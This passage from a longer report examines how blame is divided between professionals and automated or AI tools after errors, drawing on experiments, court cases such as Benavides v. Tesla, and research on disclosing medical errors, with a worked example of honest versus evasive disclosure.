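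In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had handed control back to the pilots, and one of them had raised the nose instead of lowering it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

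A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of an aircraft. Elish points out that this rule has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over much of the flying. Court filings raise a similar difficulty, since the signer is responsible for the whole text however little of it they wrote.

Observers can be quick to blame the operator. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the safety features Volvo had built into the car were off because Uber's system was driving. Within days, a newspaper quoted the local police chief as saying that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, might face charges.

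Elish also gives a case in which blame fell on the machine rather than its operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed no dose. The public learned of the overdoses nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had spent months on the causes and traced them to the manufacturer, and a headline blamed a "computer mistake". Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a well-publicised accident. Anyone investigating a failed check therefore has a reason to wait before blaming anyone.

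These cases illustrate the idea but can't show how often it applies, and it fits some professionals better than others. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, had far more control than the reactor operators, because he chose ChatGPT himself and knew of free websites where he could have looked up the cases. The idea fits the freelance writer of the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list better. He publicly took all the blame, and he had certainly failed to check the list, but the syndicator and the newspaper had also failed to catch the invented books. An explanation that accepts all the blame can therefore also leave out much of what went wrong.

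### When a driver and a machine both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people blame machines less than humans. In the first of three experiments, 786 Americans read about a car with two drivers, one in charge and one who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In one version, the driver in charge headed for a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

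When a machine was in charge and a human failed to step in, observers gave the human a blame score of about 73 and the machine 57. When the human was in charge and the machine failed to step in, the human scored 78 and the machine 53. When both drivers were machines, each scored about 68.

The results for cars with two human drivers complicate Elish's account. Each of those drivers scored about 74, so sharing a car with a machine made little difference to how much participants blamed the human. Participants blamed the machine less when a human was there, but they did not shift that blame to the human. Even so, Awad and colleagues expect juries who think this way to put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve safety.

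When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a machine about as much as a human. The gap also disappeared in the third experiment, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so it may depend on both drivers having clearly done something wrong. Low expectations of the machine don't explain the gap, because participants rated humans and machines as equally competent.

Observers also judge a human supervising a self-driving machine more harshly for intervening wrongly than for failing to intervene, even when the harm is the same. A human who left the machine's fatal mistake uncorrected scored about 73, while one who wrongly overrode the machine and killed a pedestrian scored about 87. In the second experiment the figures were 70 and 83. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers may therefore learn to leave a machine's mistakes alone. Someone checking an AI-drafted report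 may be similarly reluctant to make changes, because changing a correct figure to a wrong one is plainly their own error, whereas a wrong figure they left alone can still be blamed on the software.

### A radiologist who misses what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied a professional's liability more directly, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentage who said no and so sided with the patient or family.

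| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Support for the plaintiff rose by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13 or 14 in the cancer case when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist had missed. It did not change measurably when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

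Participants had some reason to be harsher, because an alert should prompt a radiologist to look again. But an alert deserves less weight the more often the AI raises false alarms, and most of the extra blame in the bleed case disappeared when participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and are more sympathetic once they know it makes mistakes. The error rates had a weaker effect in the cancer case. With roughly 136 people per version, changes of six or seven points could easily be due to chance.

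A radiologist who knew these results would have an incentive not to mention the AI's alert. In the bleed case, 56% of participants found fault when the account they read mentioned no AI, and 73% did when they knew an AI had flagged the scan. The explanation "the bleed was subtle and I missed it" may be accurate but incomplete, so the recipient should check the hospital's systems for what the AI flagged.

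If others will learn of the alert anyway, the radiologist will be blamed less for adding that the AI often raises false alarms. If the AI missed the bleed too, it helps to say that the AI is nearly always right when it clears a scan, because this implies that the bleed was hard to see. Both statements can be true of the same product, so a speaker can truthfully quote whichever rate helps. For example, if an AI reads 1,000 scans and flags 80, of which 40 show a bleed, half of its alerts are false. If 9 of the 920 scans it clears also show a bleed, it is still right about 99% of the time when it clears a scan.

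The recipient should therefore ask for both rates and, more importantly, whether the radiologist knew them when reading the scan. A radiologist who had learned from months of false alarms to discount the alerts is describing a real cause that the hospital can address. But citing a figure first heard from a lawyer is a post-hoc rationalisation, even if the figure is accurate.

The results also give radiologists an incentive to agree with the AI, even before any error happens. Baird makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and adds that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. A radiologist who orders a scan because of a doubtful alert may record that the image looked suspicious when the real reason was fear of a lawsuit. Nobody is likely to ask for an explanation, since the scan will usually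 show nothing and no one will sue.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In a later study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the same group had 282 participants read about a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it.

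When the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist did two, 74 of 140 did (53%). The bleed, the alert, the radiologist's conclusion and the injury were the same in both versions. Penn State's March 2026 announcement of the published study said that participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after one reading, but the increase calculated from the counts is about 41%.

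The two-reading figure is close to the 56% who found fault in the earlier experiment when the radiologist used no AI. Reading the scan independently first may therefore remove most of the added blame for disagreeing with a correct AI, though a comparison across two experiments is only suggestive. The AI was right in both versions of the later experiment, so the experiment didn't test whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI also missed the bleed.

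There is more to this than bias. The question was whether the radiologist took reasonable care, and reading a scan twice is more careful than reading it once, even if the second reading did not help this patient. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices must weigh the time a second reading takes against the reduction in legal liability.

Participants accepted as fact that both readings took place, but in a real inquiry somebody has to establish that. Radiologists could benefit from writing "I formed my own view before looking at the AI", which is easy to type whether or not it is true. They could also benefit as much from a cursory first look as from a thorough one. Better evidence would be a first opinion that the radiologist had to save, with a timestamp, before the software would display the AI's result. That record would show what the radiologist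 concluded and when, though not how carefully they looked.

### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

In the radiology experiments, the radiologist who disagreed with the AI was always wrong. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied disagreement over treatment and included doctors who harmed a patient by following the AI. They recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses. Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

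Doctors who accepted a recommendation for the standard dose scored highest, at 5.77, and those who rejected it scored lowest, at 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.09 and those who rejected it 4.55. Participants seem to have given doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI.

In both versions where the doctor accepted the advice, the AI was wrong for this patient. This means participants were most lenient towards doctors who let a mistaken recommendation take effect, which human oversight is supposed to prevent. Judging by these results, a doctor benefits from recording that "the system recommended this dose and it matches the guidelines", but gains nothing from recording a doubt. A doctor who noted a doubt and went ahead anyway might even look worse, though no researcher here tested this.

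In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views are of particular interest because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All three groups again thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give standard care than to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, no group judged accepting the advice significantly more or less reasonable than rejecting it.

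Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points on the scale to 0.71. The cause is unclear, because attitudes to AI may have changed after 2020, and the recruitment and question wording also differed somewhat. The German doctors were more lenient overall, giving about 6 out of 7 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice, whether it was for the standard dose or the unusual one. Doctors conducting an internal hospital review may therefore favor the explanation "I followed the system" at least as much as a jury would.

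### Does it help to blame the machine?

Tobia's results suggest that following an AI protects a doctor, whereas in Bernstein's experiment, radiologists got no clear protection from an AI that made the same mistake they did. The experiments used different comparisons. Tobia and colleagues compared only doctors who followed the AI with doctors who rejected it, while Bernstein also included a version without AI. Among Bernstein's radiologists who used AI, those who agreed with it also did much better than those who disagreed, by 23 points in the bleed case. Both experiments therefore indicate that contradicting an AI is risky, but agreeing with it may be no safer than never having used one.

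Studies conflict more sharply over whether a machine's involvement reduces the blame on the human. It hardly did in Awad's experiments, but *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) found that it did. In that study, 300 adults aged 18 to 35 read about a legal decision that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. They rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI only searched for and organised documents, 4.44 when it drafted a recommendation, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis. The AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

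The most likely reason is how much control the human had. Awad's second driver always had the duty and the power to step in. Liu and Li reduced the reviewer's authority and opportunities to intervene as they enlarged the AI's role, and they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these changes. Awad's second experiment supports this explanation, because the human's score fell to about 33 when the car was fully autonomous and the person inside had nothing to do.

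Two other experiments found that machines can take some of the blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a decision to a machine avoided punishment more easily than people who delegated it to another person. *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) describes an experiment in which people conversed through a messaging app. When a conversation went badly, participants held their human partner less responsible if the app had been suggesting replies. The AI was the crumple zone and protected the human, the reverse of Elish's pattern. In both experiments the person had handed over a task or accepted help with it, and had not been assigned to catch the machine's mistakes.

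On this evidence, people receive less blame when they describe their own part as small, especially if nobody had made them responsible for checking. Saying "I only looked for obvious procedural errors" would have helped Liu and Li's reviewer, but it would be little help to a lawyer under Rule 11, who would be admitting that the required check never took place.

Yet Schwartz, Hersh and Deloitte all played down the AI's role when they admitted using it. They apparently expected that admitting heavy reliance on it would count against them with a judge or a paying client, and they were probably right. Someone who receives such an explanation and expects professionals to blame the AI may therefore miss that they more often understate its role, at least in court.

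### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Real juries seldom say publicly how they divide blame between a person and an automated system, but one in Miami did in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla, which left most of it with McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

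The case resembles Awad's version in which the machine drives and the human fails to step in. The human gets about 55% of the total blame in that version, and the jury gave McGee somewhat more, about two-thirds. But Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers, and $200 million in punitive damages puts a great deal of pressure on this one. A jury can evidently judge the same defendant quite differently when it assigns a percentage of fault than when it sets damages.

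The jurors also had information that no experimental scenario contained. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025), the jurors saw recovered data showing that Autopilot had charted a path directly through the couple. They could also consider Tesla's explanation that it had made a mistake about this evidence and honestly hadn't thought it was there, as Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports.

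Tesla said that McGee had accepted responsibility "from day one", while at the trial he testified that Autopilot had "failed him". These accounts are compatible, because a driver can believe both that he should have been watching the road and that the car should have braked. But the first account helps the manufacturer and the second helps the people suing it, and an investigator who stopped at the first would have had little reason to examine the software.

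Tesla, which had argued that manufacturers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", has appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million if the court counts only the $43 million that Tesla owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla in the case, listed the appeal as pending that summer on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The 33% finding may not stand, and even if it does, one verdict on unusual facts would be weak evidence about juries in general.

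### What written scenarios leave out

Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs that state who was wrong. In a malpractice trial, the parties usually dispute this, and each side calls experts. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they gave participants no expert testimony. Tacconelli and colleagues add that their results come from a single cancer case, and that judgments may differ with other stakes or time pressure.

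Researchers also discard the answers of people who did not read carefully. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of about 2,060 participants for failing comprehension questions about the scenario. This makes the experiment cleaner, but a court can't screen its jurors this way.

Jurors also have to reach a decision together. Suppose that a court drew six jurors at random from the participants in the double-reading experiment. All six would favour the patient from the start about 17% of the time after a single reading, and only 2% of the time after two. Most juries would therefore begin divided, and the outcome would depend on discussion, which these experiments did not include. Discussion might correct a juror who had misunderstood a false-alarm rate, or it might strengthen the majority's view. The drop from 75% to 53% is in individual opinions, so the difference in trials lost could be larger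 or smaller.

The most important omission for anyone assessing explanations is that none of these researchers varied what the professional said about the error. They varied facts such as whether the AI had raised an alert. Mentioning or hiding those facts in an explanation may have the same effect, but the researchers did not test this. An attempt to hide an alert might also be discovered, and the judges in *Mata* and *Fletcher* said that candour would have helped the lawyers.

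### Separating the care from the AI's answer

The person who receives an explanation is also an observer, and may be as susceptible to these effects as a mock juror. As a precaution, the investigator can copy the design of Bernstein's experiment. Some colleagues get the scan and the radiologist's notes with all mention of the AI removed, others get the full file, and each is asked whether the reading was careful. If only those who saw the alert find fault, the investigator should ask whether the alert deserved attention, which depends on the AI's false-alarm rate and what the radiologist knew about it. If both groups find fault, the AI's answer matters much less.

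This requires several colleagues in each group, because two people may differ for reasons unrelated to the AI. A small office won't have that many, but it can ask one outsider to judge the work without the AI's output, write down that opinion, and then judge the work again with the output.

Investigators should also avoid making the checker a moral crumple zone. Before deciding how much to blame the person who signed, they should list who else controlled or knew what, including who chose the software, who decided how many documents one person had to check in a day, and who had heard about earlier errors. At Three Mile Island, that list would have included the managers who kept the reactor running with a clogged pipe.

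## Telling the people affected

A person harmed by an error often hears about it from someone who may be to blame. Medical researchers have studied these conversations for more than twenty years, mostly in cases without AI, and lawyers and consultants who have to tell a client about an error can learn from their findings.

### What patients ask and what doctors answer

Thomas Gallagher, a doctor at the University of Washington, and colleagues ran 13 focus groups with 52 patients and 46 doctors for *Patients' and physicians' attitudes regarding the disclosure of medical errors* (2003). Patients wanted to be told about every harmful error. They wanted to know what had happened and why, what would be done about the consequences, and how the doctors would prevent a recurrence, and they wanted an apology. The doctors agreed in principle but said they chose their words carefully. They would describe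 the harm but often avoided saying that an error had occurred or what had caused it.

Many of the doctors wanted to apologise but feared it would create legal liability. In the University of Washington's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003), Gallagher said that patients who got no apology concluded that the doctor didn't recognise how upsetting the error was. He also criticised hospitals for giving doctors the mixed message to disclose the error but say nothing that would imply blame.

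*Choosing your words carefully* (2006) reports a larger survey by the same group. Gallagher and colleagues sent 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada one of four descriptions of a serious error and asked which scripted statements they would use. Of these doctors, 56% would mention the harm but not the error, and 42% would say explicitly that an error had occurred. When it came to explaining the error, 19% would volunteer nothing about the cause, and 63% would give no specific information about preventing the error from happening again.

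Statements to patients about an error can differ by only a few words. MDedge's *Physicians often unsure how disclose medical errors* reports preliminary results for a scenario in which a patient received 100 units of insulin instead of the usual 10. It found that 54% of doctors would give the patient both numbers, while 36% would say only that the patient had received more insulin than needed. When apologizing, 54% would say they were sorry "about what happened" and 43% would say they were sorry the patient was "harmed by this error". A patient who hears the first apology might think the harm was a normal side effect of insulin.

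Doctors were also less open about errors the patient was unlikely to notice. Only 32% would explicitly mention such an error, compared with 51% when the error was fairly apparent. Most of the errors in this report are also hard for the people affected to notice, because patients can't read their own scans and clients seldom look up case citations. Among surgeons, 19% would mention the error, compared with 58% of medical specialists, though the two groups read different scenarios.

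Fear of being sued doesn't fully explain the careful wording. A companion study, *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients* (Gallagher, Waterman and Garbutt, 2006), found that doctors who saw a greater risk of a lawsuit were no less likely to disclose errors, and that two-thirds of doctors thought full disclosure reduced that risk. Perhaps fear affects how doctors phrase the news more than whether they give it. What doctors say in surveys may also differ from what they do. *Most physicians still don't disclose errors* (2007) reports that nearly all of 538 doctors and medical students said they would disclose a hypothetical error, but fewer than half had ever disclosed a real one. Some, especially the students, may not have had one to disclose.

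Clinicians can tell a patient about both an error and a harm and still leave the patient unaware that the error caused the harm. Clinicians did this in a focus-group study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. The researchers proposed counting a statement as disclosure only if it gives the patient enough information to "connect the dots".

### Disclosure conversations in simulation

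Researchers can rarely record real disclosures, so they stage them. In *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure*, Shannon, Espin and colleagues (2025) filmed 49 pairs of doctors and nurses telling an actress about an error. In one scenario, a doctor had written "7U" for seven units of insulin and a nurse had read it as 70. In the other, staff had lost a tissue sample that might have shown cancer. Each conversation lasted about ten minutes. The pairs made 154 apologies in total, about three per conversation, though two pairs never apologised.

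Shannon and colleagues noted what the clinicians were discussing when they apologised. In 94% of the conversations, at least one apology came in response to the patient's distress, and in 76% one came during discussion of who was responsible. In 41%, a clinician apologised while describing their own feelings; one surgeon mentioned a sleepless night. Shannon and colleagues argue that these last apologies may sound like regret for the clinician's own discomfort, but they did not ask the actresses how the apologies sounded. They also counted expressions of sympathy as apologies, so three apologies may have included no admission of fault.

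In *Error disclosure*, Grossniklaus, D'Addario and colleagues (2025) played 102 trainee doctors three video clips of a patient whose care team had overlooked a suspicious mammogram report for a year, and recorded their replies. Over the three replies, 92 trainees apologised, but only 66 admitted that there had been an error and 59 acknowledged the delay, even though this was a classroom exercise with no risk of a lawsuit.

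Members of the public then rated each reply on a five-point scale. In the first clip the patient asked whether the lump had been visible a year earlier. Trainees who accepted responsibility in their answer scored about half a point higher than those who didn't, after allowing for what else they said. Answers with an apology scored about a third of a point higher, as did answers with a plan to prevent similar errors. In the two later replies apologizing made no clear difference, which suggests that an apology should come early.

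Trainees who mentioned their own feelings also scored higher in the first two replies, contrary to what Shannon and colleagues would expect. But only four or five trainees did so in each reply, and they did it briefly. Saying "I'm also very upset about this" takes a few seconds, and the patient can then go on talking about the cancer.

A few trainees played down the error. One said that finding the cancer a year earlier might not have made "a huge difference", and another said that it is hard for humans to avoid mistakes. Raters seemed to dislike such remarks, but there were too few remarks to be sure. The first may prove medically correct, but it is still a denial of seriousness when it comes from the person who missed the report, before a cancer specialist has examined the patient.

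### Full and partial apologies

*Apologies and Law* (Robbennolt, 2024) reviews research on what makes an apology work. A good apology identifies the wrong and the harm, admits fault, and expresses regret. It may also promise change or offer compensation. Many apologies don't admit fault. "I'm sorry, but" introduces an excuse, "I'm sorry if" casts doubt on whether anyone was harmed, and "I'm sorry that you are having a problem" attributes the problem to the listener.

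In an earlier experiment, Robbennolt asked university staff to imagine that a neighbour on a bicycle had run into them and broken their arm. The neighbour offered to pay their out-of-pocket costs. Some participants read that the neighbour had not apologised. Others read a partial apology, in which the neighbour was sorry they were hurt, or a full one, in which the neighbour also took all the blame for the accident and explained why.

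| Apology | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

A partial apology mainly left people undecided. They thought the neighbour was no more regretful or likely to be careful in future than one who had said nothing. The full apology improved their opinion on both points, although it also removed any doubt about who was at fault.

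Only about 21 people read each version, so the rise from 52% to 73% represents four or five people. In a second experiment with 361 participants, the type of apology had no significant effect on whether people would settle, though full apologies again improved their opinion of the neighbour. There were some signs that partial apologies did harm when the neighbour was clearly at fault or the injury was severe, and that they helped when fault was unclear or the injury was minor. The evidence that a full apology makes people think better of the speaker is therefore stronger than the evidence that it settles claims.

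Robbennolt found that an apology tends to lower what injured people hope to get from a settlement but raise what their lawyers aim for, presumably because the lawyers hear an admission they could use in court. An apology that satisfies a patient could therefore lead the patient's lawyer to seek a larger settlement.

### Offering compensation, and protecting apologies by law

Some hospitals run communication-and-resolution programmes, in which they tell patients about the harm, investigate, and explain what they found. If care fell below the accepted standard, they apologise and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. The University of Michigan's health system ran the best-known early programme, and hospitals in Massachusetts later adopted the approach. According to Robbennolt's review, case studies of such programmes, including evaluations in both places, have generally found that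 claims, legal costs and resolution times either fell or stayed the same, but rigorous evaluation is still developing.

This is reassuring for a hospital that fears more claims, but comparing one hospital before and after it started a programme can't show that the programme caused the change. If lawsuits against a hospital fell by half while lawsuits against hospitals throughout the state fell by a third because legislators had capped damages, about two-thirds of the hospital's fall would probably have happened anyway. Comparison with similar hospitals helps with this problem, but it can't show how much the apology contributed, because patients in these programmes also receive an explanation and sometimes money. A fall in claims could also mean that patients received fair compensation sooner, or that they accepted less than a court would have awarded.

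*Recognition of medical error* (Miziara and Miziara, 2025) describes a larger study of 15,028 disclosures of serious events and 1,302 malpractice claims. Disclosure was not associated with an overall increase in claims.

Apology laws have a less encouraging record. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) counts 39 US states, plus the District of Columbia, that prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators expected doctors to apologise more and patients to sue less. The researchers tested this with malpractice claims for 90% of the doctors in one specialty nationwide. For doctors who regularly perform surgery, the laws made no substantial difference. For those who don't, the laws increased the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment.

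McMichael and colleagues suggest that what the patient already knows helps explain this. Surgical patients are more likely to be aware of the risks, whereas other patients may not know that anything went wrong until the doctor apologises. The apology is inadmissible, but a patient who has heard it can look for other evidence.

These results are compatible with those from the hospital programmes. An apology law makes it safer to say sorry, but it doesn't require anyone to investigate the error or offer compensation. Many of the early laws protected only expressions of sympathy and left admissions of fault usable in court, so they may have encouraged the partial apologies that had so little effect in Robbennolt's experiments. This is only a possible explanation, because the study measured the effect of the laws and did not observe any apologies. The extra lawsuits were not necessarily a bad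 result, since some may have come from patients with good claims they would otherwise never have known about.

A hospital or law firm therefore can't promise its staff that candour will reduce their liability. The stronger reason to tell patients and clients is that they need the information to decide what to do next, such as whether to have further treatment or appoint a new lawyer.

### Whether to mention the AI

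Hardly anyone has studied what patients hear after an error involving AI. The closest study, *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 109 staff at a Romanian medical university and its hospitals and clinics. On a scale from 1 to 5, staff rated their confidence in explaining, documenting and reporting an AI error. Legal and compliance staff averaged 3.8 and nurses 2.8. The 43 who had witnessed an AI error or near miss averaged 3.4, compared with 2.9 for the rest, but were also more inclined to change how they worked in order to protect themselves legally.

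The survey included only 11 legal and compliance staff, combined talking to patients with reporting to the institution in one score, and did not record what anybody had told a patient. Staff who knew more about the legal rules were more confident, even within the same profession, but this doesn't show that teaching the rules would help. If the difference between lawyers and nurses is real, it matters because patients usually ask nurses their questions. Shannon and colleagues warn that nurses who had no part in planning a disclosure may have to answer evasively, which makes the hospital seem to be hiding something. Nurses should know what the patient has been told about the software before the patient asks them.

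Patients in Gallagher's focus groups wanted to know why an error had happened. If AI contributed, an answer that omits it is incomplete. The omission can also create a second grievance, as it did for the Australian employment department when Deloitte left AI out of its first explanation. Some patients don't care whether their doctor uses AI. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared it to a plumber's tools, which a customer has no reason to ask about, but he was talking about routine care. Whether to tell patients beforehand that AI will be used is a separate question.

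Mentioning the AI carries two risks, which are good reasons to word the explanation carefully but don't justify leaving out part of the cause. The patient may lose trust in software that is useful on the whole, and that trust may be hard to restore. Two of the studies reviewed in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found that patients think people learn from their mistakes but AI systems can't. The patient may also think the professional is mentioning the AI to shift the blame.

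### Mentioning it without making it an excuse

Patients seem to want a person to answer for the error. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, Norwegian participants said it was easier to hold a human accountable than a machine. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) offers similar evidence from an experiment. Its 512 participants read about an AI "doctor" that had failed a patient, and their trust recovered more when the failure was attributed to the AI doctor itself than to outside causes. People may judge a human doctor differently, but it would be odd if they were more tolerant of a human who blamed something else.

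Blaming the software may not help legally either. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that organisations that defend British doctors against claims say a faulty AI tool is no defence to negligence. Many doctors apparently agree. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of junior doctors said the clinician alone is responsible when something goes wrong while AI is being used, and another 48% said the clinician shares responsibility. None held the developer solely responsible.

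A doctor can also accept too much blame. If the hospital ignored earlier complaints about the software, the patient needs to know that too.

Speakers can check whether they are using the software to explain the error or to excuse it by deleting every sentence about the software. If the rest doesn't explain what a person should have done and didn't, the software was an excuse. It also helps to describe the human failure first. Speakers should be wary of quoting the software's accuracy, since it may sway a patient as it swayed some mock jurors.

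### Before anyone knows the cause

Shannon and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 members of US health plans in which 98.8% wanted to know about an error as soon as staff discovered it and 97.1% wanted a full explanation. Staff can't do both in one conversation, because nobody has the full explanation on the first day.

Waiting for the investigation to finish would leave the patient uninformed for weeks. But Gallagher warns in Relias Media's *Survey* that patients get angrier when information comes in "dribs and drabs" and they have to keep asking for more. The best compromise is probably to give the patient all the established facts at the first meeting, say what is still unknown, and set a date for the next conversation. The speaker has to keep that date even if there is nothing new to report.

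On the day the error is discovered, a lawyer can tell the client that three of the cases in the brief don't exist, that the firm filed the brief without looking them up, and that the firm doesn't yet know who or what put them there. The client can use the first two facts immediately.

Before the cause is known, professionals may be tempted to guess, often by blaming "a software glitch". If the guess is wrong, they have to withdraw it, and the correction will look like a changing story. While fault is unclear, it is appropriate to express sympathy without admitting fault, provided the speaker returns with a full apology if the investigation finds an error.

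When an AI makes an error, part of the cause may stay unknown, because it can be difficult to establish why a model missed a particular spot on a scan. If that happens, the hospital should say so, and it should still be able to explain why no person caught the error.

An AI error may also have affected other patients. A tired radiologist may miss one finding, but a software fault, or a scanner setting that the software handles badly, could affect every scan the software has read since its last update. Miziara and Miziara treat errors that affect several patients as a distinct problem, and recommend that clinical experts assess each patient's care and its possible consequences. The first patient will often ask whether anyone else was affected, so the hospital should start looking for other cases before the conversation.

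### A missed nodule

Suppose a man has a chest scan in January because of a persistent cough. The hospital's software, which marks possible nodules, marks none. The radiologist sees this result, reads the scan and reports that the lungs are clear. In October a second scan shows a tumour in the right lung, and a small nodule is visible in the same place on the January scan. The hospital mixes the January scan with several others and gives them to two other radiologists, without the software's result or any hint of what happened. Both report the nodule.

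An evasive disclosure might go like this:

> "Your new scan shows a growth in your right lung. Looking back, there was a very subtle area on the January scan, which the AI system didn't flag. These things are much easier to see in hindsight. I'm so sorry you're having to go through this. The important thing now is to concentrate on your treatment."

Almost every sentence is defensible on its own, but together they attribute the miss only to the AI system. The patient could leave without realising that a person had read the scan and reported it clear. The radiologist apologises only for the illness and doesn't mention the nine months. The remarks about subtlety and hindsight imply that nobody could have been expected to see the nodule, though two colleagues did.

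A complete disclosure takes longer:

> "I have bad news about your scan, and I made a mistake. There is a growth in your right lung that may be cancer. It was already there in January, as a small spot. I read that scan and reported that your lungs were clear. I should have reported the spot, and I'm sorry. Because I didn't, you have lost nine months when we could have been investigating it. I don't know how much difference that will make. The lung specialist is seeing you on Thursday and is the best person to ask. We use software that marks possible spots, and in January it marked nothing, but it was still my job to look at the whole scan. We don't know why the software missed the spot, or whether its result made me look less carefully. A radiologist from another hospital is looking into both questions, and we are rechecking other scans on which it marked nothing. I will ring you on the 14th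 to tell you what we have found, even if we haven't finished. The hospital will also talk to you about compensation. What would you like to ask me?"

The radiologist should stop after the first paragraph and wait, because few people can take in the rest straight after hearing the word "cancer". The radiologist mentions the software late, and the account would still include an admission without those sentences. The radiologist also does not say that the software's clean result caused the lapse. It may well have done, but the radiologist may be unable to tell, like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

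A hospital lawyer may object to the radiologist saying "I should have reported the spot". The risk of saying this depends on local law and the terms of the radiologist's insurance, so the hospital should settle its policy on such statements in advance. Here the admission reveals little, because the patient's file already contains both the January scan and the radiologist's report that it was clear.

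If the two colleagues had also missed the nodule, "I made a mistake" might have been untrue. The radiologist could then say that the spot is visible now that everyone knows where to look, that two colleagues who didn't know also missed it, and that the hospital is still finding out whether the scan should have been read differently. The radiologist would still tell the patient about the nine months and the software.

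## Deciding what candour should earn

Once the recipient has tested an explanation and found the missing check, someone has to decide on a penalty. A judge can fine the signer or remove them from the case, a regulator can suspend their licence, and an employer can dismiss them. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit said that candour (prompt, complete and accurate admission) would probably have earned Hersh a lighter sanction. It did not say how much lighter, and other courts have given candour very different weight.

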